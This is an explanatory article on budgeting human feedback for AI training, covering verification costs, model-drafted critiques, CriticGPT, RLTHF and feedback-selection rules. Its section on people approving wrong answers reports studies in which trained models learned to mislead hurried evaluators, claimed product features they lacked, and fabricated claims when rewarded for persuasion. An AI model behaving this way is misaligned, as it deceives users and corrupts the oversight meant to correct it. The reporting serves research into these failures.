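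The project mainly avoided the need to read whole books by having labelers judge each summary only against the text the model had worked from, either a passage or a set of earlier summaries. This cut the time to minutes but hid some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage, and a labeler who saw only that passage could not have known this was wrong. Labelers also agreed less often when the earlier summaries were incoherent. Because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next, summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single step.

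### Why checking is often easier than producing

The usual argument for buying judgments on hard tasks is that checking a solution takes less work than finding one. Wei's first example is Sudoku. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve, but a person can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes, however long it took to solve, by looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

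The same reasoning applies to anything people find by trial and error. If an attempt takes *g* minutes to make and *v* minutes to check, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then finding a solution takes on average

$$\frac{g + v}{p}$$

minutes, while checking someone else's takes *v*. With five minutes for each and one success in a hundred, producing a solution takes 1,000 minutes and checking it takes five. The rarer the successes, the larger the advantage, because *p* has no effect on the time to check.

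A developer can also spend part of the budget up front to make checking cheaper. Wei points out that a good set of test cases, like an answer key for math problems, lets a program check any number of attempts at a coding task. On such tasks, an hour spent writing tests may be worth more than an hour of any of the five kinds of feedback.

### Where checking is as hard as doing, or harder

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, but checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's most extreme example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. AI widens this gap by making production faster. Monperrus notes that AI can now generate a scientific paper in minutes, while each submission still takes reviewers hours.

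Omissions are hard to check because nothing in the output points to them. One of the models trained by Wu and colleagues summarized *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, without mentioning that he had been president. Almost anyone would notice that, but if the model had left out the central event of an obscure memoir, a labeler would have had to read the book to notice. Comparing the summary with another one might reveal the omission, but only if the other summary mentions the event.

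Claims that nothing is wrong are also expensive to check. If someone reports a security hole in a particular function, a programmer can go straight to that function. The claim that a program has no security holes concerns every line and every possible input. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this kind of checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, a person needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance that she still hasn't found it after *V* minutes is

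$$e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain a serious fault. A fault she misses costs *c* minutes to deal with later, and one she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. The checking time that minimizes the total is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

as long as *q* is above *q*†. If it is below, checking isn't worth the time. With the best checking time, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected fault is exactly *q*†.

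Under this formula, as faults become harder to find, the best checking time gets longer and more faults still get through. Take Lijo's example values of 600 minutes for *c* and 10 for *R*, and suppose 30% of drafts are faulty. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, she should check each draft for 18 minutes, and 0.8% of drafts will go out with a fault. If it takes 50 minutes, she should check each draft for 63 minutes, and 8.5% will go out with a fault.

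People who trust the drafts too much will check less than they should. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing short briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Human reviewers might react less sharply, but they also have to guess how often a model is wrong.

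Judging which research is promising is difficult in another way, because an expert can finish the reading and still not know. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith expects people to judge empirical AI safety research fairly well, since experiments can test it. People mostly have to judge conceptual work by thinking about it, which he considers a weak method, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good. When a colleague wrote the proposal, reviewers can at least take into account that she was probably trying to do good research. They know less about how an AI system arrived at its proposal, so they have to rely more on the text. Comparing two research proposals may take an expert only half an hour, but nobody may know for years whether the expert chose the right one.

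A developer can sometimes make checking easier by requiring the model to supply evidence. When two large primes are multiplied, it is very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but it is easy to check given the two primes. Similarly, a model can attach a quotation to each factual claim or a test to each function it writes. This reduces κ in Lijo's formula, so reviewers find more faults in less time. It does little to reveal omissions, since a model can't attach a source for something it left out.

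### Critiquing answers to exam questions

Few experiments have timed the same people both answering questions and judging answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) timed 32 people at both tasks in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Most were full-time data annotators, and all had bachelor's degrees, 22 in science or technical subjects and 10 in the liberal arts. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question.

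Some participants answered a question and wrote out their reasoning. Others each saw two of these worked answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Participants in a third group each saw the two answers and two critiques of them, and did the same. The researchers assigned these roles at random, so the critics were on average no more able than the people they judged. The table shows how often each group's answers were right and how many minutes they took.

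| Exam | Answering | Critiquing two answers | Critiquing two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min |
| Figure puzzles | 65%, 16.7 min | 75%, 16.0 min | 80%, 15.0 min |
| Civil service test | 70%, 16.3 min | 84%, 15.5 min | 86%, 12.6 min |
| English reading | 49%, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min |

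Averaged over the five exams in this experiment, critics were right 11 percentage points more often than people who answered directly, but they took only 8% less time.

The critics had an advantage because they started with two worked answers, but they didn't simply copy one. In mathematics, they scored 83%, whereas picking one of the two at random would have given them 66%.

In mathematics, one critique and the two answers it depends on take 44 minutes in total. A majority vote among five people who answer separately takes 73 minutes and scores 82%, about the same as the critique, so critiquing saves about 40% of the time. On the figure puzzles and Chinese reading, the vote of five did slightly better than a single critique.

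The benefit of the second round of critiques is less certain. The second round raised the mathematics score to 91%, but a vote among first-round critiques scored 87% with what Wen and colleagues count as equal effort. That is a difference of two or three questions out of 64. On Chinese reading, the two methods scored the same.

### Critiquing answers from a stronger model

An oversight budget usually pays people to judge a model's answers, which cost almost nothing to produce. Wen and colleagues tested this kind of judging on harder mathematics questions and on a reading test for students majoring in English. Two versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and the critiques for the later rounds. People who answered these questions by themselves scored lower than either model.

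The last three columns show how many points more accurate people were than the model outputs they had just judged. Those outputs were answers in the first round and critiques in later rounds.

| Exam and model | Model's answers | People's own answers | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46% | 44% | +7.0 | +8.6 | +3.9 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63% | 44% | +5.5 | +8.6 | +1.6 |
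| English, 7B | 52% | 34% | +7.0 | +5.5 | −0.8 |
| English, 72B | 66% | 34% | +1.6 | −1.6 | +3.9 |

People usually improved on the model even when they could not have matched it alone. But the gains were small, and in three of the four cases they had shrunk by the third round. If these exams also had 64 questions each, a gain of 1.6 points is one question. The researchers had also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. That makes a gain easier to detect, but a developer's own tasks will include many where a critique can't change the result.

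The results are still a clear reason not to buy demonstrations on tasks like these. A person took 23 minutes to answer a mathematics question and was right 44% of the time. Training the larger model on those answers would teach it from examples worse than its own. Critiques of its answers took 25 minutes each and were right 69% of the time. For 100 questions, critiques take 42 hours and yield five or six more correct answers than the model gave by itself, which is nearly eight hours of work per additional correct answer.

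### Professional work

Exam questions take minutes and have known answers, unlike most professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from people in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks call for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Other professionals took an average of 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to assess a model's version of a task for the first time.

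This ratio is approximate because the times for doing the work are estimates by the people who submitted the tasks, checked by other professionals, while the review times were recorded by software. The paper also gives a longer average for the same tasks, 9.5 hours, which would mean reviewing takes only 19% as long as doing the work. Either way, the saving is much clearer than in the exam experiment, probably because a reviewer doesn't have to produce the spreadsheet or the slides.

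Reviewing professional work is also slow and unreliable in absolute terms. In GDPval, a comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. If one version is always better and experts make mistakes independently, each expert is wrong about 18% of the time. Under those assumptions, a single comparison gives about 0.33 bits of information about which version is better. A developer who has paid for that much reading should therefore ask for more than a choice, such as the detailed reasons GDPval graders wrote for their rankings.

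Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate whether an expert should try a model's version before doing the work herself. Let *H* be the time to do the task, *R* the time to review the model's version, *M* the model's own running time and *w* the share of its versions that are good enough. Trying the model once takes an average of

$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

minutes. This is less than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, or about 28% at these timings. GPT-4o beat the human version 12.5% of the time, so reviewing its work first would have slowed experts down. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. A better model would save more, but Lijo points out that reviewing every output limits the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model never fails. As models improve, most of the cost of a finished product therefore becomes the cost of checking it.

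The formula assumes that the expert throws away an unsatisfactory version and starts again. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, instead recorded how long experts took on the same 220 tasks with and without AI. Experts took about 23% less time with AI, including the time spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Their work also seems to have been better, because the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat it only about half as often as it did the work of unaided experts. An AI judge made those comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32. The experts could use AI however they liked, so the 23% doesn't measure the saving from correction alone. The results still suggest that experts can make cheaper and better demonstrations with AI than without it.

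These times don't include the losses from mistakes that reviewers miss. Additional experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to human work and judged about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In a field where one such mistake wastes weeks of work, Lijo's formula gives a much longer review time than the average task needs.

Reviewers may also get worse at spotting mistakes if they stop doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on automated systems lost skills and became less vigilant. They recommend that organizations rotate reviewers and help them maintain their skills. A developer could do both by having reviewers occasionally write demonstrations.

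### When people approve wrong answers

Training a model on people's judgments rewards it for whatever makes them approve. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that people approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A = p\,t + (1 - p)\,f$$

The model can raise its overall approval rate, *A*, by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half its answers are correct, and people approve 70% of the correct ones (*t*) and 41% of the wrong ones (*f*). Increasing the share of correct answers by ten percentage points would raise *A* by 2.9 points, while increasing *f* by ten points would raise it by five. As tasks get harder to judge, *t* and *f* get closer, so the model gains less approval from being right.

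In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in tests with people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in three minutes. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely changed. With one of the two reward models used for the stories, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%.

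Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. They corrected these problems for one of the two reward models and switched to a newer language model that could take in the whole story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the tests with people.

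The original study is therefore still good evidence that people in a hurry approve many wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. The correction also matters for budgeting, because a reward model that isn't given the story is in the same position as a labeler who has no time to read it. Saving money on reading can leave the model being trained with no way to raise its score except by sounding convincing.

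Models can also learn to mislead when people judge an answer before they see its results. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied AI assistants in a simulated shop, where customers could see prices but had to ask about a product's features. When an assistant had no information about a feature, it claimed the product had it in 21% of cases before training for customer satisfaction and 85% after. When the assistant knew the feature was missing or unsuitable, it still described it favorably in 12% of cases before training and 68% after. Tests of the model's internal estimates suggested it had become less likely to report the facts, not more confused about them.

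A later rating can fix part of this problem. *RLHS* (2025) compared an assistant trained on immediate ratings with one trained on simulated ratings that took later consequences into account. In a study with people, the assistant trained on immediate ratings got slightly higher satisfaction scores at first, but its customers did worse by an objective measure. Customers' immediate ratings of that assistant did not correlate significantly with the objective measure, while ratings of the other assistant did. A developer may therefore learn more from one rating a week after purchase than from several at checkout, though following up with customers costs more.

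Rewarding persuasion directly has a similar effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, one model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. No person judged these exchanges, so the result is better evidence of what the reward encourages than of what would fool people.

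A developer may not notice that its labels have become unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of them was enough to halve the reward signal, but the usual measure of accuracy hardly changed. Agreement between labelers could provide a warning, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most major papers on training with human feedback leave it out.

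As with corrections, a more direct test is to have someone recheck a random sample of approved outputs with the full source material and no time limit. If 20 out of 100 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to detect changes as large as those in the simulated shop. The sample should include outputs from late in training, when the model has had the most opportunity to learn what people will approve.

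## Critiques drafted by a model and checked by a person

A reviewer with three minutes to judge a summary can't read the 5,000-token story it is based on. A model can read the story in seconds, list faults in the summary and point to the passage that supports each claim. The reviewer then only has to check those claims.

On the museum problem, a model's critique might be that line six should read 1,224. The labeler can check that with one sum, without reading the other nine lines. Critiques save more time on omissions, which are hard to spot unaided. If the critique is that a memo leaves out the tenants mentioned on page 140 of a report, she can turn to that page, search the memo for "tenants" and have an answer in a minute or two. A vague critique such as "the argument is thin" saves her almost no time, since she has to read everything to check it.

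### The cost of checking a claimed flaw

The labeler has to test each claim, and the time she spends on false ones is lost. False claims often take longer to test than true ones, because she can confirm a real fault as soon as she sees it but has to make sure the passage is sound before she can reject a false claim.

Let *q* be the share of outputs with a serious fault. The model's detection rate *d* is the share of faulty outputs in which it reports the fault, and its false-alarm rate *a* is the share of sound outputs in which it reports a fault that isn't there. The checking time for each real fault is

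$$t_{\text{true}} + \frac{(1-q)\,a}{q\,d}\; t_{\text{false}}$$

where the fraction is the number of false claims for every true one.

Take 100 of the ordinary memos from the earlier price table, each of which needs 10 minutes to read the report, 2 to read the draft and 3 to look for a fault. Suppose 20 memos have a serious fault, and a labeler working alone finds 12 of them. A model with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 15% makes 15 true claims and 12 false ones. True claims take three minutes to check and false ones eight. (All these rates and times are invented.)

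| What the labeler does | Faults found | Minutes | Minutes per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all 100 memos | 12 | 1,500 | 125 |
| Checks the 27 claims | 15 | 141 | 9 |
| Checks the 27 claims, but must read the report and memo first | 15 | 465 | 31 |
| Afterwards searches the 73 memos without a claim | 3 more | 1,095 | 365 |

Most of the saving depends on whether the person checking can test a claim without doing the full reading. The last row assumes that the faults the model missed are no harder for her to find than the others. Even then, finding each one costs nearly three times as much as finding a fault did before the model's screening, because so few are left.

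Checking false claims takes 96 of the 141 minutes, and that share grows as the memos improve. If only two memos in 100 were faulty, the model would still make about 15 false claims, and checking would take 81 minutes per real fault.

She may also accept some of the 12 false claims. If she accepts a quarter of them, three of her 18 accepted critiques are wrong, and training on those three would push the model to change something that was right.

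### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this arrangement in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models far weaker than today's. They trained language models to imitate critiques that labelers had written, then asked labelers from the same pool to find as many faults as they could in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting.

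Some labelers worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, and could accept one with a click and edit it. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some deliberately misleading ones with a planted flaw that was hard to detect.

| Measure | Working alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
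| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labelers found about 50% more faults in summaries when they had the model's critiques to help them. The share of valid critiques barely fell, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the model offered, although the person who judged validity had also written the misleading summary. Most of the extra faults were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out.

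With the model's help, labelers produced about 50% more valid critiques in roughly the same hours. They took slightly longer because they had more critiques to write, and the whole task took at most about ten minutes, so there was little time to save.

The model's critiques were still helpful less often than those written by people. A model can therefore be a worse critic than the labelers and still be useful to them, as long as they can easily discard its bad suggestions. Even with the model's help, the labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

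### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A person who checks claims learns only about the faults the model puts into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their models could detect more than they could explain, so they measured three abilities by the quality of the answers each one led to:

- **Producing:** the model writes one answer.
- **Judging:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
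- **Explaining:** the model writes two answers and critiques both. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

Suppose, with invented scores, that answers average 5.0 from producing, 5.4 from judging and 5.2 from explaining. Judging improves on producing by 0.4, so the model's ratings distinguish some of its good answers from its bad ones. Explaining recovers only half of that gain. In the other cases, the model's rating was right but its critique gave the person no valid reason to reject the answer.

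On the summaries, the models were better at judging than at explaining, by about the same amount at every model size. The same was true of a set of logic puzzles, but on addition and reading-comprehension questions they were better at explaining. The researchers suggest that a model might judge a summary well without finding a fault in it if it recognizes the style of a labeler whose summaries often have faults and marks the summary down for that. The summary results also depend on labelers' ratings of the answers, and the same project had shown that labelers miss a lot.

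A developer can collect the model's rating of each answer along with its critique. If the model rates an answer as probably flawed but the person checking the critique can't confirm any of its claims, that answer is a good candidate for a full human reading.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI's next study moved from summaries to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review Python code that ChatGPT had written.

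To train a critic on human ratings, a developer needs raters who can tell a good critique from a bad one. For CriticGPT, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and could easily see which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

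Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code without help and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That test arguably favored people, since it used only bugs that a person had already caught once. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs.

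CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques that were about as thorough as the model's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors.

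The contractors mostly left the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. They therefore helped mainly by removing false claims, and a bug that CriticGPT missed could easily remain unnoticed.

CriticGPT caught more bugs when it made more claims, but more of those claims were false. The researchers could adjust the number of claims, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would take a separate round of data collection and training. A developer who can quantify the harm from mistakes can at least estimate the best setting. Suppose a missed bug takes up an hour later on, and checking takes three minutes for a true claim and eight for a false one. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if it has more than a 12% chance of being true. When missed bugs do a lot of harm, it makes sense to let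 the critic raise many doubtful points, provided that reviewers are alert enough to reject the false ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings.

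The two figures combine the effect of reading a critique with the effect of CriticGPT choosing which answers to send. The combined effect is what matters to a developer who wants to recheck old labels. If both kinds of review take equally long, a reviewer finds about four times as many bad labels per hour with the critic as without it. When people received the highest-scoring critiques first, the results improved further and the number of invented problems fell.

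The code samples were short, and the study didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted reviews would write better code. The researchers warn that a critic can add its own consistent biases to the labels. People can correct some of a critic's mistakes, but those in Wen and colleagues' exam experiment usually improved only a little on the model critiques they judged.

### Sending people only the doubtful labels

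A model can also label everything and leave only its likely mistakes to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with pairwise comparisons:

1. A general-purpose language model picks the better output in every pair, guided by a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these choices. The program then computes a margin for each pair, which is the reward model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one.
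3. Pairs with a large positive margin keep their labels. Those with a strongly negative margin get the opposite label automatically. People label pairs with margins in between, starting next to the reversed ones.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the trusted machine labels, and the process repeats.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.2 means the reward model gives the language model's choice only a 55% chance of being preferred, so a person should look at that pair. A margin of −3 means the chance is 5%. The program sets its cutoffs where the ranked margins start to change sharply.

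Xu and colleagues report labels about as accurate as full human annotation, using only 6 to 7% of the human labels, on one dataset of chatbot conversations and one of Reddit summaries. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained on the fully human ones.

At the 1.8 minutes per comparison that OpenAI measured, labeling 10,000 pairs takes 300 hours, and labeling 6 to 7% of them takes 18 to 21 hours. But the pairs that confuse a model may also take people longer. If they take three times as long, the human work comes to between 54 and 63 hours, or about a fifth of the 300 hours.

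The method depends on the language model's mistakes showing up as low or negative margins, which won't happen if the model is confidently and consistently wrong. Suppose it nearly always picks the longer answer. The reward model learns from those choices that length is good, so pairs in which the longer answer won get large margins and no person sees them. If the language model occasionally picks a shorter answer because it is better, that pair may get a strongly negative margin, and the program then replaces a correct label with a wrong one. The reward model can't catch this kind of error because it learned from the labels it is supposed to check.

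As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data, to detect any major mismatch between the model and the user. None appeared in their experiments. In a set of 10,000 pairs, however, that is fewer than ten checks. If 10% of the trusted labels were wrong, ten random checks would find no mistakes 35% of the time. Checking 100 labels would take about three hours and almost certainly find several mistakes. A developer should also check some of the automatically reversed labels.

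### Judging research proposals

RLTHF assumes that the language model can at least roughly predict what people prefer. That assumption looks doubtful for AI safety research, where experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

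The labels took a lot of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and four of ten AI safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. For the final test, they also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points.

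Each researcher spent two and a half hours on every five questions, including discussion, which comes to about 90 hours in total. That is roughly an hour of expert time for each of the 92 pairs, although the same work also produced many less certain preferences.

With so few pairs, Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The pairs also come from only 50 proposals, which makes the estimate even less certain. None of the other models in the study beat chance by more than the margin of error.

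A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5's accuracy did rise with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

Some of the models' mistakes followed a pattern. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can catch this cheaply by running every pair in both orders and sending a person the pairs whose verdict changes. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, even though they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on that. That check wouldn't reveal this bias, because the model could make the same mistake in both orders.

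The recorded discussions suggest how much a model's critiques could help experts with this work. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A critique that quotes the misread sentence or names the earlier paper could settle many of these, and the researcher could check it in minutes. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A critique might inform those judgments, but the researcher couldn't check it quickly.

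Models do much better when experiments can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about one-thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95% interval for its compute advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times. A developer with few expert hours should therefore use them to choose which problems to study, and let models do more of the experimental design.

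## Rules for choosing what to buy next, with a worked budget

A developer who spends the budget a little at a time can follow a greedy rule, meaning one that always picks whatever looks best for the next step:

1. For each kind of feedback, estimate what the learner would gain from one more usable item. This is the expected information gain if someone can calculate it. For a large language model nobody can, so the developer uses the recent improvement in the trained model per item.
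2. Multiply by the chance that the item will be usable. People skip questions, give up on hard demonstrations and write critiques too vague to act on.
3. Divide by the time one item takes.
4. Buy the kind with the highest result, update the estimates and start again.

If *G* is the gain from a usable item of kind *i*, *p* the chance of getting one and *c* its cost, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{p_i \, G_i}{c_i}$$

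Suppose a demonstration would give three bits about what the person wants, nine in ten are usable, and each takes 6.5 minutes. It scores 0.42 bits a minute. A comparison that gives 0.53 bits in 1.8 minutes scores 0.29, so the developer buys the demonstration. If a second demonstration would give only one more bit, its score is 0.14, and the comparison is the next purchase. (The bits are invented.)

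Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, subtract the value of the person's time from the information gained, instead of dividing the gain by the time. This requires deciding how many bits a minute is worth. Suppose one question gives 0.8 bits in four minutes and another gives 0.3 bits in one. If a minute is worth 0.05 bits, the long question is better, with a net gain of 0.6 bits against 0.25. If a minute is worth 0.25 bits, the long question loses 0.2 bits and the short one gains 0.05. Dividing favors the short question without putting a value on time, which suits a fixed budget. But subtracting also shows when to stop. The researchers prove that, on average, a robot should stop asking as soon as no available question gains more than the time it takes is worth.

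### Where the greedy rule fails

The proof about stopping assumes that answers overlap, so no question becomes more valuable later. This holds for information about a reward but not for training a language model, where comparisons may do little until the model has been trained on some demonstrations. If neither kind of feedback does much alone, the greedy rule will buy neither, even if both together would help.

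The remedy is to score a package as one item. Suppose 100 demonstrations and 600 comparisons together would raise a test score by ten points. They take about 29 hours, so the package yields 0.35 points an hour, even if the demonstrations alone would yield almost nothing. Start-up time is part of the package too, so if labelers need ten hours of training before they can write good critiques, those hours count toward the first batch.

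Even when the aim is only to learn a reward, looking one step ahead can miss a better plan, because an answer may be valuable mainly for showing which question to ask next. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so Bıyık and colleagues use the greedy version, though they note that it isn't guaranteed to come close to the best series.

Results also depend on how the learner measures gain. A leading method at the time chose the questions whose answers the robot could least predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by this measure, showing someone two identical clips is a perfect question, because their answer is random. In tests with a simulated car, a simulated throwing robot and a real robot arm, people found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. A developer who sends people the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are least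 certain risks the same problem, since some of those pairs are ties. Offering an "about equal" button helps, and in simulations it reduced the number of wrong answers.

A buyer who relies on early estimates can also drop a good option after a few unlucky results, and then never buy the items that would correct the mistake. The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, a temporary addition to the score of any option with few results so far.

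### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues' method starts with demonstrations and then asks for comparisons chosen by information gain. They prove that this order gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative before or after the comparisons, but a robot that has already seen one can choose better comparisons.

The theorem compares two orders of the same purchases, so it doesn't help a developer decide how many demonstrations to buy. It assumes that people's choices follow the rationality formula and that they would give the same demonstrations whether asked earlier or later. The second assumption fails if the developer picks tasks to demonstrate based on where the model still goes wrong. The proof is also secure only for a single follow-up question. For a longer series, it assumes that the greedily chosen questions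 beat those the robot would have asked without the demonstration, and greedy choice doesn't guarantee that.

In simulations of four tasks, collecting demonstrations before comparisons was consistently better, but only slightly. Having a demonstration at all mattered more. With one demonstration, a robot learned as much from ten comparisons as it did from 20 to 35 without one. In those tasks, the first demonstration was worth buying if it took less time than 10 to 25 comparisons. Having three demonstrations instead of one helped with landing a spacecraft, helped only early on with driving, and slowed learning with a robot arm, for which good demonstrations are hard to give.

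Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They preferred the robot that had learned from the mixture. They didn't find the mixture significantly easier to provide, partly because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question. A labeling budget would have to cover those roughly 11 minutes of waiting. The researchers had matched the two sets of feedback by how much a simulated robot learned from them, not by how long people took to provide them.

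In their grid experiment, Jeon and colleagues let the rule choose either a demonstration or a comparison in each round. It tended to choose demonstrations early and comparisons later. The rule scored a demonstration by the average number of possible rewards it would leave, but a comparison by the number left after the worse of its two possible answers. This put comparisons at a slight disadvantage and may have delayed the switch to them.

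Whether demonstrations should come first depends on the task. In simulations by Anand and Saisubramanian, a robot that had to push a box without causing damage did better on a small budget when demonstrations came before corrections, but one that had to get past vases did better with corrections first. The best kind of feedback can also change during a job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that labelers may become less reliable as they tire, in which case it may be worth switching to a kind less affected by mistakes.

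### Adding prices and preferences

Anand and Saisubramanian's method chooses among formats such as approvals, corrections and demonstrations, taking into account what each costs and how likely the person is to respond. It gives format *f* the score

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f \, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

where ψ is the chance of an answer, *C* the cost, *V* the information term, *t* the number of rounds so far and *n* the number of times the person has answered in that format. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The square root is the exploration bonus. After 100 rounds, it adds about 0.96 to a format with five answers and 0.30 to one with 50.

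Dividing by *V* is odd because it favors formats with a low *V*, while the paper describes the method as choosing the most informative format. One possible reason is that *V* measures how far the retrained model still is from the person's feedback, so a low value could mean that the robot learned well from it. A developer who wants to reward information gain should put it in the numerator, as in the greedy rule.

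Under this method, the robot also chooses which situations to ask about. It sorts them into groups, asks about every group, and asks more about those where the most recent answers contradicted its predictions. A developer could do the same with prompts grouped by topic.

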